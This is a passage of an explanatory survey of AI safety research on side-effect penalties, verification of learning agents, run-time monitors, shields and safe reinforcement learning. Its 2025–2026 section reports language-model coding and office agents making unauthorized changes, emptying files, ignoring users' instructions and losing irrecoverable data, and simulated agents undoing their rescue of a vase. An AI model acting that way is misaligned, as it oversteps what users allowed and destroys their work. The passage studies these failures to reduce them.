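Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without the list. Working at DeepMind, they wanted a reinforcement learner to avoid disrupting its surroundings without a designer naming each possible disruption. Their agent receives

task reward − β × deviation,

where the deviation measures how far the world is from some *baseline* state, and β sets how much that matters. They too used the example of an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

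This abandons the strict ranking of 1994, because a large enough reward will now outweigh any penalty. The result also depends on β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each test environment and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, judged by a score hidden from the agent. The designer of a household robot has no such score with which to choose β for a real kitchen.

One measure of deviation is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This treats every irreversible act alike, so breaking a hundred vases counts as no larger a deviation than breaking one. *Relative reachability*, proposed as an alternative, is the average loss, over all possible states, in the agent's ability to reach them.

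This is better, but the penalty still levels off quickly. Suppose a room has ten vases that a robot can break but not mend, so that each combination of whole and broken vases is a possible state. If we ignore how long it takes to reach each state, breaking the first vase puts half of the states permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all ten gives a penalty of about 0.999, so the first vase adds about as much to the penalty as the other nine together. Krakovna and colleagues suggested letting people weight some states more than others as future work, but this would bring back part of the designer's job.

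### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which the 1994 formulas used. To test it in a changing world, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer return the world to its starting state. An agent with the relative reachability penalty therefore took the dish off the belt, though its only task was to walk to another square. Without any penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone.

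The next candidate is the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for letting him. But in another test, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the DeepMind team called *offsetting*.

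They recommended the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The method penalizes the agent once for each change, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later. To catch delayed harm, such as when the agent places a vase on the belt, the method also simulates what would follow from both states if the agent then did nothing.

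| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's dish | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |

The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts the time needed to reach a state. The experiments used tiny grid worlds and a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so they show which incentives each baseline creates but not whether anyone could compute that baseline for a real kitchen.

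The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the vase back, but it also removes the incentive to tidy up. The construction robot would be penalized once for leaving its steamroller on the highway and then have no reason to drive it away. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes offsetting that people want from offsetting that they don't. The restore constraint already made that distinction for goals that a user can state exactly. A reward given at the moment of rescue doesn't specify that the vase should stay off the belt. If the goal does specify this, the constraint allows that change and still requires the robot to close any drawer it opened on the way.

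Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it on the seats. Under the older inaction baseline, an agent that has already made a large change has a reason to reverse it. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that this baseline doesn't account for harm the reversal may do.

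The right baseline depends on what people have already arranged to their liking. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order at the start, while the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way are in good order. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. A designer cannot use a formula to determine which assumption is true of a particular kitchen.

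Some researchers looked for a definition of harm that relies less on the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, but someone has to choose those tasks. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues returned to the kind of planner Weld and Etzioni used in 1994 and defined side effects by what other agents can still do. In one of their problems, a truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can no longer go there. Their planner minimizes such losses, so it has to search for a best plan, which Weld and Etzioni had tried to avoid. Computers are much faster than in 1994, but the search still needs a model that includes the oil and the animals.

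### Side effects in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a penalty that suits real environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and penalizes only changes for the worse. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that such measures require a view of the whole state of the world, which an advanced agent in an open environment doesn't have.

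Softbots are now ordinary products. Coding agents built on large language models run commands on their users' computers, and researchers have started to measure the damage. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, describe an agent that has to append one file to another so that the user can run the script again without adding the same text twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the source file. On 150 such tasks, leading agents did what the user asked 95% of the time, but only 37% of all attempts succeeded without causing the harm that the researchers were testing for.

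Chen and colleagues had a model reword ordinary tasks until an agent completed the task and also did harm, and they kept only those tasks. Those figures therefore don't estimate how often agents cause damage in everyday use. But the agents in the final test were stronger than any model used to build it, so greater ability had not removed the problem.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers more ordinary office work, although its 201 tasks also contain deliberate traps. Eleven language models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models. Ambiguous requests account for much of the overall rate, because the models often guessed when they should have asked. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

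To score these runs, the researchers had to list every change that each request authorized. Like dont-disturb, this approach depends on a list, but a stricter one, because any change missing from it counts as a violation. Writing the list is practical for a test designer who knows each task in advance, but a user who makes a new request every few minutes is unlikely to do it.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tests a penalty for harm, in this case on language-model agents whose favours to each other sometimes harm a team that isn't present. The penalty worked partly by making the agents less willing to help at all. Automatic reports of the damage caused by an agent's edits worked better. The most precise reports cut harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while favours overall rose from 77.5% to 87%.

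*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a method for choosing β, the weight on the penalty. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method raises β after each violation and lowers it slightly after each safe action. With a target of one violation in twenty actions, nineteen safe actions cancel the effect of one violation.

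Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is safe and that every violation is detected. The guarantee covers only the average rate, so a softbot could meet a 5% target and still delete an irreplaceable thesis. It therefore suits frequent small harms better than rare large ones.

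Zhong and colleagues instead made the agent's actions reversible. Of the incidents they collected where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that the user could not fully recover. Explicit instructions were a weak defence, since agents ignored them in 38 of the 290 reports and lost them from memory in 28. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo what each command did. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

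With YoloFS, agents succeeded as often as before on 112 routine tasks and interrupted the user less. YoloFS doesn't need a list of harms or a value for β, but it relies on the user to read the changes before accepting them. It also protects only what is on the disk, so an email, a leaked password or an oil slick on a highway takes effect before anyone can review it.

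## Can an agent stay provably safe while its plan changes?

Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action as it builds a plan, and the agent then carries out that plan unchanged. But a robot that works for months out of human reach will meet situations its designers did not foresee. It may have to revise the plan itself, and any revision could invalidate the tests. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, answered Weld and Etzioni's call to arms by addressing agents of this kind. She wanted an agent to prove, after each thing it learns, that it still obeys rules set in advance, and to finish the proof quickly enough to carry on working.

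### Plans that a program can search

Her running example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and delivers them to an intermediate rover. The intermediate rover takes them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a *finite-state automaton*, a diagram of states with arrows between them. The lander's states are transmitting, pausing and receiving. At each step, every machine picks an action that its current state permits and observes what the others do. Each arrow has a condition, which lists the combinations of actions that make the machine follow it. If the lander transmits while the intermediate rover receives, the lander moves from transmitting to receiving.

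To find out what the machines can do together, a program merges the three diagrams into one. The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. The machines also have 12 possible joint actions.

Gordon considered two classes of property. An *invariant* requires that something never happens. In the example, the intermediate rover must never deliver while the lander transmits, because the lander would have to take in new data while sending old data. A *response* requires that whenever one event happens, another eventually follows. For instance, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. Logicians write the two forms as □¬p and □(p → ◇q), where □ means "always", ¬ means "not", → means "implies" and ◇ means "eventually". In a response, p is called the *trigger*.

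*Model checking* means searching all reachable states of a finite model to see whether a property holds. For an invariant, the program follows every transition from the starting states and looks for the forbidden combination. For a response, it looks for a loop that a trigger can lead into without the required reply ever occurring. Loops matter because a plan has finitely many states, so a run that never ends must keep returning to some of them. When a property fails, the program outputs a sequence of actions that violates it. Gordon cites a model checker that found an error in a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

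The rover plans satisfy both properties, though Gordon doubts that most readers could tell this from the diagrams. In her scheme, a model checker tests the plans before the mission. In the field, the agent makes one small change at a time and checks the plan again. If the check fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan, though Gordon left methods of repair for later work.

### Which changes need no new check?

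The agent can *delete* an arrow, *add* one, *specialise* one by narrowing its condition, or *generalise* one by widening it. It can also combine two of these steps to move part of a condition from one arrow to another that starts at the same state.

Deleting and specialising preserve every property the plan already had. The proof treats a plan as the set of all endless action sequences it permits, and a plan has a property if every sequence in the set has it. Removing an arrow or narrowing a condition can only take sequences out of the set, and the remaining ones already had the property. The response still holds if the agent deletes an arrow between a delivery and the reception, because the deletion also removes every sequence that used the arrow. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can therefore delete "transmit" from its plan and continue without checking the plan again.

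The proof covers only sequences that never end. If a deletion left the machines with no possible move just after a delivery, the proof would leave out that unfinished sequence, even though the lander had received nothing. Gordon rules this out by assuming that the learner always leaves a next state for whatever the other agents do. She adds that the learner must check that the plan is not useless. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy every property by deleting everything, much as an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint.

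Adding and generalising are not guaranteed to preserve the invariant. If the agent adds an arrow whose condition is the forbidden combination, and the machines can reach it, the invariant fails.

Moving a condition is safe in some cases. Suppose a state already has arrows to two others, and the agent moves an action from one arrow to the other. The agent could already take that action in that state and could already reach both destinations, so the change makes nothing new possible and any invariant still holds. The same is true if the agent moves the action to a loop that leads back to the same state. Gordon calls this change *stay*, and it suits an agent that can no longer go on to its next task and has to wait where it is.

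But these moves can violate a response property. In Gordon's counterexample, action a takes an agent from state 2 to state 3, and action d must eventually follow every a. The agent then moves a from that transition to the loop at state 2. The plan now allows the agent to take b and then repeat a forever, without ever taking d.

| Change to a joint plan | Invariants | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or narrow its condition | Safe | Safe |
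| Move a condition to an existing arrow, or to a loop back to the same state | Safe | Check again |
| Move a condition to a new arrow that leads elsewhere | Check again | Check again |
| Add an arrow or widen its condition | Check again | Check again |

These results hold when all the machines follow one joint plan. If each keeps its own plan and changes it separately, only deleting and specialising remain safe. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it keeps transmitting at the point where it used to switch to receiving. The intermediate rover still starts delivering at that moment, so it can now deliver while the lander transmits. The invariant forbids this, although the change looks like a harmless wait in the lander's own diagram.

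Gordon gives a real example of people making a local adaptation that had distant effects. In 1991 New York's electric utilities were short of power, and the telephone company AT&T put its own generators on the local grid to help. By her account, this overloaded the grid and cut off AT&T's own power. The failure then spread through the national communications network and stopped air travel across the country.

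### Rechecking only what changed

For changes without a guarantee, Gordon wrote *incremental* checks, which examine only the parts of a plan that the change could affect. In her smallest example, the arrow from state 1 to state 2 has the condition a, and action e must never happen. The plan permits the sequence a, b, b, d, d and so on, and the original check established that it contains no e.

The agent now widens the condition from a to "a or c", so the plan also permits c, b, b, d, d and so on. Because c leads to the same state as a, everything that can follow it has already passed the check, and the agent only has to confirm that c is not e. A full check would reach the same answer by searching the whole plan.

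The equivalent shortcut for responses is less exact. Suppose d must eventually follow every a, and the plan permits a, b, b, d. If the agent widens the last condition from d to "d or c", it can do a, b, b, c and perhaps never reach d. The shortcut therefore accepts c only if c also counts as a response to a. It also rejects any change that introduces a new trigger. It never accepts a change that breaks the response requirement, but it can reject a safe one, for example when d was certain to come later anyway.

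Both shortcuts work only when the change widens a condition in a joint plan. For other changes, the incremental check starts at the altered state, follows the altered action and searches everything that can come after it. In the worst case it searches the whole plan, and the agent saves no work. The method also can't handle properties that depend on earlier events, such as a rule that the lander must have received something before it transmits.

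### Half a billion times faster

Gordon timed her methods on three agents with 12 joint actions and either 25 or 45 states per agent. With 45 states each, the joint plan has 45³ = 91,125 states, and its table has more than a million entries. She tested five invariants and five responses, with six sets of randomly generated plans for each property, so every average covers 30 runs. These are the averages for the larger plans. The first two rows include the time to rebuild the joint plan.

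| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest incremental check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Invariant | 0.40 seconds | Under 0.002 seconds |
| Any change | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Widening | Invariant | 0.21 seconds | 2 millionths of a second |
| Widening | Response | 48 minutes | 6 millionths of a second |

Gordon's best-known figure, a speed-up of about half a billion times, comes from the last row. It somewhat overstates the quick test's advantage, because the full search continued after finding a violation and listed every one, more than 12,000 per run on average, while the quick test gives only a yes or no. Gordon's more general incremental check, which also listed every violation, took 40 minutes. The difference between that and the full check was not statistically significant.

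The quick test also raised many false alarms. It rejected 22 of the 30 changes to the larger plans, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistaken. Gordon replies that the agent could test a long series of changes until one passes and still finish far sooner than it would with a single full check. This is a good answer when many different changes would do, but it helps less if a damaged rover needs one particular change and the test wrongly rejects it.

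Gordon used random plans because evolutionary algorithms, the kind of learning she had in mind, usually start from them. These algorithms make random changes to a population of plans and keep the ones that perform best. Each plan also had to satisfy its property at the start. For the responses, she ensured this by removing every trigger, as if the far rover never delivered anything.

Plans like these are reasonable for measuring computing time, which depends mainly on how many states the program visits. They don't show how often learning would make a useful plan break a rule, or how often the quick test would raise a false alarm about such a plan. No violations occurred in the runs with unrestricted changes, which Gordon attributed to the particular plans that happened to come up. She also tried her methods on the rover example and reported significant speed-ups, but gave no figures.

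The guarantees are narrower than the word "safe" suggests. A response property has no deadline, so the lander would satisfy it however late it received. The plans also describe actions but not their effects, so if the rover drops its samples on the way, the property still holds as long as the lander carries out the action "receive". Someone still has to write the properties, as with Weld and Etzioni's constraints. Gordon's example of a testable version of Asimov's law is "Never delete a user's file".

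### Are only logic-based learners safe?

Gordon's methods need a plan that a program can search state by state. Some researchers went further and argued that learning itself has to work with explicit logic. *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* is a paper from *Safe Learning Agents*, a 2002 symposium held by AAAI, the main American association for AI research. It defines a learning agent as safe if people can predict and analyse its learned behaviour. In reinforcement learning, behaviour emerges from many small adjustments, and nobody states it as a rule. The paper therefore concludes that designers should use methods that learn rules.

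*Inductive logic programming*, one such method, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and some background knowledge. Given a family tree and a few examples of grandparents, it might learn that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. The paper also recommends *explanation-based learning*, in which a program uses what it already knows to explain a single example, then turns the explanation into a general rule.

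An engineer can read and correct the grandparent rule, which is impossible with a single weight in a neural network. But a readable rule can still be harmful, and people can prove things about a learner without being able to read what it has learned. The same symposium included work by Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto on a reinforcement learner with proven limits on its behaviour, which is a counterexample to the claim.

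Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, later compared the method with neural networks. They found that people can read, edit and often verify its results. However, it works only on data that are already neatly symbolic, and it lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks. They also point out that changing one example from true to false can completely change the learned rules. This is a serious weakness for online learning, because an engineer who understands the current rules still can't predict what the program will learn next.

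Another paper from the 2002 symposium tested what happens when a planner uses learned rules straight away. It assumes that learning should not stop an agent from solving any problem it could solve before. A sandbox can protect this ability by keeping new rules out of use until they pass a trial. This doesn't suit an agent that must apply its learning almost immediately, so the researchers tried an incremental procedure instead.

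The planner was Blackbox, which had done well in recent competitions. It used an algorithm called FOIL to learn *search-control rules*, which guide a planner towards some options and away from others. Its ability to solve problems fell sharply under the incremental procedure.

FOIL is a form of inductive logic programming, so this learner was of the supposedly safe kind. The likely cause is that a rule learned from the first few problems excluded steps that later problems needed. A rule that only removes options is like Gordon's deletions in that it cannot introduce a harmful plan but may leave no useful one. The danger of having no plan depends on the job. A softbot without a plan leaves the disk unchanged, but a rover without one may sit on a slope until its batteries run down.

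### From proofs to monitors

Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, restated her results in *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (2006). In a 2014 interview with MIRI, a Californian research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, she said she was still proud of the speed-up, but that the plans in her experiments were tiny compared with those agents would typically use. In her experience, the computation required makes formal methods hard to scale to complex real problems. Over her career she had come to prefer run-time checking, in which a separate component watches the system while it works.

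Her own example supports this. Each additional agent with 45 states multiplies the number of joint states by 45, so six agents have more than eight billion. By 2000 researchers had checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states, using techniques that avoid visiting each one. But none of these techniques was designed for a plan that keeps changing, and Gordon noted that many apply only to certain systems and few are fully automatic.

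Other groups that took up Spears's work also moved towards monitoring. She told MIRI that researchers at NASA's Ames centre began a series of related projects after she gave a talk there around 2000. They checked a system's inputs and outputs while it ran, and replaced her temporal logic with properties from control engineering, such as stability. John Rushby's group at the research institute SRI International continued with model checking at first, but later turned to run-time monitors.

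A monitor can't fully replace a proof. It can stop the rover from delivering while the lander transmits, because that violation happens at a definite moment. But no monitor that only watches events can establish that the lander will never receive, because it could still receive at the next step. A designer can solve this by adding a deadline, but Gordon's method could not handle deadlines. Gordon also pointed out in 2000 that blocking a forbidden action at run time does not guarantee that the rest of the plan still achieves its goal.

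What the agent does after a failed check therefore matters, and Spears considered self-repair the most critical topic for future work. She and her colleagues had built swarms of robots that hold a formation through simulated physical forces, which also restore the formation after a disturbance. The repair is not always optimal, but it needs little computation. She proposed adding a monitor above such a controller to provide strict guarantees for tasks where she thought approximate repair would not be enough, such as controlling an aircraft's wing.

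### Changing the model and the proof together

Some later researchers kept the proofs but changed what the agent has to prove during operation. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, 2019) gives a reinforcement learner several models of its surroundings, each with a proof that certain actions are safe if the model is accurate. Its *verification-preserving model updates* change a model and its proof together, so every new model also has a proof. Engineers prepare these updates at the design stage, which spares the agent a long search while it is operating.

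While the system runs, the agent discards any model that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. For example, a car with one model for dry roads and another for ice must keep a braking distance that is safe on both until it has seen enough to rule out ice. The guarantee holds as long as one of the models is accurate. Gordon's proofs cover changes to the agent's own plan. This guarantee also covers mistakes about the world, but only those for which someone has prepared an alternative model.

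A *shield* is a component that blocks a learner's actions when they would break formal rules. Designers usually derive those rules from fixed assumptions about the environment. If an assumption is false, the shield may no longer protect anyone, or it may block every route to the goal. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects a false assumption during operation and repairs the rules so that the agent can still reach its goals. It weakens a goal only when necessary.

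The repairs come from inductive logic programming. Leech and colleagues had proposed using this method to write specifications for other learning systems, because people can read and correct the result before it takes effect. A shield that repairs its rules during operation loses some of that advantage, since the new rules apply before anyone has read them. An assessor would then have to approve both the original rules and the repair procedure, including how it selects goals to weaken.

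## How can a system learn by trial and error without an accident?

A planner can reject a dangerous action in advance if its model describes the danger. A reinforcement learner often starts without a model and learns what its actions do by trying them, so a delivery robot with no other source of knowledge would have to fall off a kerb to learn that it is dangerous.

The learning process can be safe even if the final policy is not, and vice versa. A robot that falls off fifty kerbs on a test track may still learn a safe policy. If a trainer catches the robot at every kerb, nothing breaks during training, but the robot may fall off the first kerb it meets alone. In a simulator, only the final policy matters, because accidents there do no harm. A robot that learns online in a real street also has to avoid accidents while it learns, a problem that the 2016 agenda calls *safe exploration*.

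García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the field into methods that change what the learner maximizes and methods that change how it explores. For example, a learner might maximize its reward minus some measure of risk, or explore under the guidance of a teacher. Most methods that change the objective are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training and do little to prevent accidents during it.

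### Averages and worst cases

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes its average total reward, but a policy with a high average can still lead to a rare disaster. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) proposed the *minimax criterion*, which judges each policy by its worst outcome instead. García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies. One earns only one point more on average, but its worst outcome is 266 points lower, so the other policy is better under the minimax criterion.

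His algorithm is a variant of *Q-learning*. For every action in every state, Q-learning stores an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result, so good and bad luck average out. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, only ever lowers an estimate:

new Q̂ = the smaller of old Q̂ and (reward + γ × best Q̂ in the next state),

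where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A single bad result therefore counts against an action permanently.

Planning for the worst case can make a learner too cautious to be useful. García and Fernández describe an experiment by Gaskett in which a learner moved near a cliff, with some randomness in its moves. Q̂-learning, a worst-case method, was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. A compromise that gave equal weight to the best and worst cases was about as pessimistic, but unlike Q̂-learning, it reached the goal in some cases. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), also called the worst-case approach typically too restrictive.

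Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The short one gives a reward of 10 on arrival and has a 5% chance of a crash. The long one gives a reward of 8 and has a 0.1% chance of a crash. A robot that crashes gets no reward. The average reward is then 9.5 for the short route and just under 8 for the long one, so an ordinary learner takes the short route.

The designer could add a penalty P for crashing. The robot prefers the long route when

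8 × 0.999 − 0.001P > 10 × 0.95 − 0.05P, which gives P > 31, approximately.

With a penalty of 30, the robot still accepts a one in twenty chance of a crash, which the designer can't easily tell from the number alone. The penalty needed to make the robot refuse that risk also depends on details of the reward, and rises to about 41 if the robot keeps its reward after a crash.

Heger's criterion ranks the two routes equally, because the worst outcome of both is a crash. If the robot keeps its reward after a crash, the criterion favours the short route, since crashing with a reward of 10 is better than crashing with 8. Heger also proposed a milder version that ignores outcomes less likely than a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the learner ignores crashes on the long route but not on the short one, so it takes the long route.

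### A limit on risk

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, measured risk by the probability of an accident. Their method starts from a set of *error states*, such as a robot in a ditch or a reactor above its pressure limit. A run ends when the system enters one. The risk of a policy from a starting state x is

ρ(x) = the probability that a run starting at x ever enters an error state.

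Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) had already used this definition. The user sets a limit, ω, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that keep ρ(x) at or below ω. With a limit of 1%, the delivery robot has to take the long route, and nobody needs to choose a numerical penalty for a crash.

Geibel and Wysotzki objected to penalties because a designer who sets one doesn't know how large a risk the learner will take. They also thought it inappropriate to weigh a chemical plant's yield against an explosion that could affect human lives. Many other methods were based on variance, which measures how widely the total reward scatters around its average. Geibel and Wysotzki rejected this too, because the variance is low even for a robot that always drives straight into the ditch.

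The learner can estimate risk the same way it estimates reward. It receives a signal of 1 for entering an error state and 0 for everything else. The total for a run is then 1 if there was an accident and 0 if there wasn't, so the average total across runs is the probability of an accident.

To respect the limit, the algorithm maximizes a weighted sum,

ξ × value − risk,

where the value is the average total reward. It starts with ξ = 0, so that only risk matters, and learns the safest policy it can find. If even this policy exceeds the limit, the task is probably impossible within it. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps and learns again after each one, until the risk goes over the limit. It then goes back to a policy that stayed within it.

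In the delivery example, the long route scores higher until ξ reaches about 0.0325. Above that value the short route scores higher, but it breaks the 1% limit, so the search ends. Weighting reward by 0.0325 has the same effect as setting a crash penalty of 1/0.0325, or about 31, the threshold calculated above. The algorithm therefore searches for the penalty that a designer would otherwise have to guess.

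A weighted sum can miss the best policy. Suppose a third route yields a reward of 8.2 with a 0.9% chance of a crash. It meets the limit and yields more on average than the long route, but for every value of ξ one of the other two routes has a higher weighted sum, so the algorithm never chooses it. Geibel and Wysotzki call their method a heuristic and say its results are generally suboptimal.

The best policy may also involve chance. A robot that randomly took the short route on 18% of its trips, and the long route on the rest, would have a risk just under 1% and earn more than one that always took the long route. Geibel and Wysotzki left out such policies for efficiency and to keep the agent's behavior predictable.

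The limit also applies to each run separately, so a robot that takes the long route a thousand times has a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

### The feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the algorithm on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. Liquid flows into the tank at a partly random rate. The tank's level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, and any level outside that range is an error state. The column works best if the outflow stays at 0.8. At each of 16 steps, the learner picks one of 21 outflow rates and loses reward according to the square of the difference between its choice and 0.8.

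The reward depends only on the outflow, so methods based on variance fail here. When Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier method by Neuneier and Mihatsch, it settled on an outflow of 0.8 however high they set its risk aversion. This policy always earns the best possible reward, so the reward's variance is zero whatever the level in the tank.

They also compared their learner with a conventional optimization method by Li and colleagues, which assumes a linear model of the tank and normally distributed inflows. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower numbers are better.

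| Controller | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learner that can see the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learner that observed the tank's level did best, but Li's method didn't use that information. With outflows fixed in advance, the learner did better than Li's method at the 20% limit and worse at the 10% limit. The learner's main advantage is that it needs no model of the tank and works with any distribution of inflows. In a harder version of the task, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within range, the lowest risk it achieved was 6.2%.

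A 6% risk might be acceptable for a tank that strays out of range, but not for the exploding plant that Geibel and Wysotzki used to motivate their definition. They estimate the finished policy's risk from test runs, but offer no guarantee before learning starts. By the 3/p rule, showing that the risk is very low would take an impractical number of runs.

The learning itself isn't safe either. García and Fernández point out that the learner has to enter error states repeatedly before it can estimate how likely they are. A delivery robot that tries the short route a hundred times would crash about five times on average. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning on a real street causes real accidents while it learns to avoid them.

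### Controllers that always go downhill

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made learning safe by restricting the learner's choices. They used a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that falls along every permitted path. For example, friction keeps reducing the energy of a ball rolling on a flat floor, so the ball must eventually stop, even if nobody can predict where. Control engineers had long used such functions for robot arms, ships, aircraft and chemical processes.

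In the strictest version of the method, an engineer designs several controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function, L, and the learner only chooses which one runs next. L must be positive everywhere outside the goal region. At each step, every controller must either reach the goal or lower L by at least a fixed amount, Δ.

Suppose L starts at 12 and Δ is 0.5. If the system hasn't reached the goal after one step, L is at most 11.5. After two steps it is at most 11, and after 24 steps it is at most 12 − 24 × 0.5 = 0. But L is positive outside the goal, so the system must have reached the goal by then. In general,

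steps needed ≤ L(start) / Δ, rounded up.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses, so the bound holds even if the learner is exploring at random or has learned something absurd. Gordon's agents had to recheck their plans after many kinds of change, but here an assessor can examine the controllers once, and the result remains valid during online learning, even if the policy changes at every step. L also never rises above its starting value. If L measures distance from the target, for example, the system can't get further away than it was at the start.

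Random disturbances weaken the guarantee because they can raise L. Perkins and Barto proved a second theorem for this case. If L has an upper limit, and every step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it by Δ, the system will eventually reach the goal with probability 1, but this may take a very long time. If reaching the goal takes 24 successful steps in a row and each has a one in ten chance, the argument guarantees only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of success in every 24 steps. A real system would probably do far better, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

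### Pendulums and robot arms

Perkins and Barto tried the method on four simulated control problems. In the simplest one, a motor has to raise a pendulum upright but is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The pendulum's energy is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it is balanced upright, so 2 minus the energy serves as L.

Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. The engineers therefore designed two controllers that push with the motion, one with full force and one with half. Both push less hard in a few positions where the motor would otherwise only balance gravity. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum drifts up to the balanced position. Since the energy never exceeds 2, the learner can't spin the pendulum dangerously fast.

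The second problem adds random disturbances, and the learner has to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright. In the other two, a three-joint robot arm has to reach a stretched-out position, with or without disturbances. The penalty depends on the arm's distance from the target and the force its motors use.

The table compares learners that used Lyapunov-based controllers throughout with learners that had more freedom. Each cell lists the Lyapunov learner's result first. Lower numbers are better, and averages are over 25 runs of each experiment. All the figures come from test trials, in which the learners did not explore.

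| Problem | Measure | Early tests | Final tests | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Seconds to balance | 25 / 584 | 21.0 / 18.7 | 35 / failed within 900 |
| Pendulum with disturbances | Seconds not upright, out of 999 | 287 / 925 | 193 / 203 | 635 / 999 |
| Arm | Cost | 445 / 2,219 | 320 / 284 | 2,412 / 244,510 |
| Arm with disturbances | Cost | 458 / 1,168 | 327 / 308 | 2,488 / 244,580 |

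The learners differed most in their early results and their worst results. The restricted learner raised the undisturbed pendulum in all of its first ten learning trials, while the freest learner failed in about 12% of its first ten.

The restriction made the final policy worse in three of the four problems. The fastest way to raise the pendulum includes braking just before it changes direction, which turns it round sooner and leaves more time at high speed, when the motor adds energy fastest. Braking briefly lowers the pendulum's energy, so the restricted learner can't do it and ends up about 12% slower. The final difference for the disturbed pendulum was of borderline statistical significance.

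Another learner had the two safe pendulum controllers and could also apply full force in either direction. It learned a faster final policy than the learner restricted to those controllers, but some of its test trials ran out of time. A guarantee therefore requires every action available to the learner to be safe.

The theorem's guarantee adds almost nothing for the disturbed pendulum, because random disturbances will eventually bring it upright under any controller. The good results come from controllers designed to return the pendulum to upright.

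"Safe" here also covers only what L measures. Every controller brings the arm closer to its target as measured by L, but none accounts for a person standing in its way. To protect that person, the engineer would have to include them in the design, much as Weld and Etzioni's user had to list the files that mattered.

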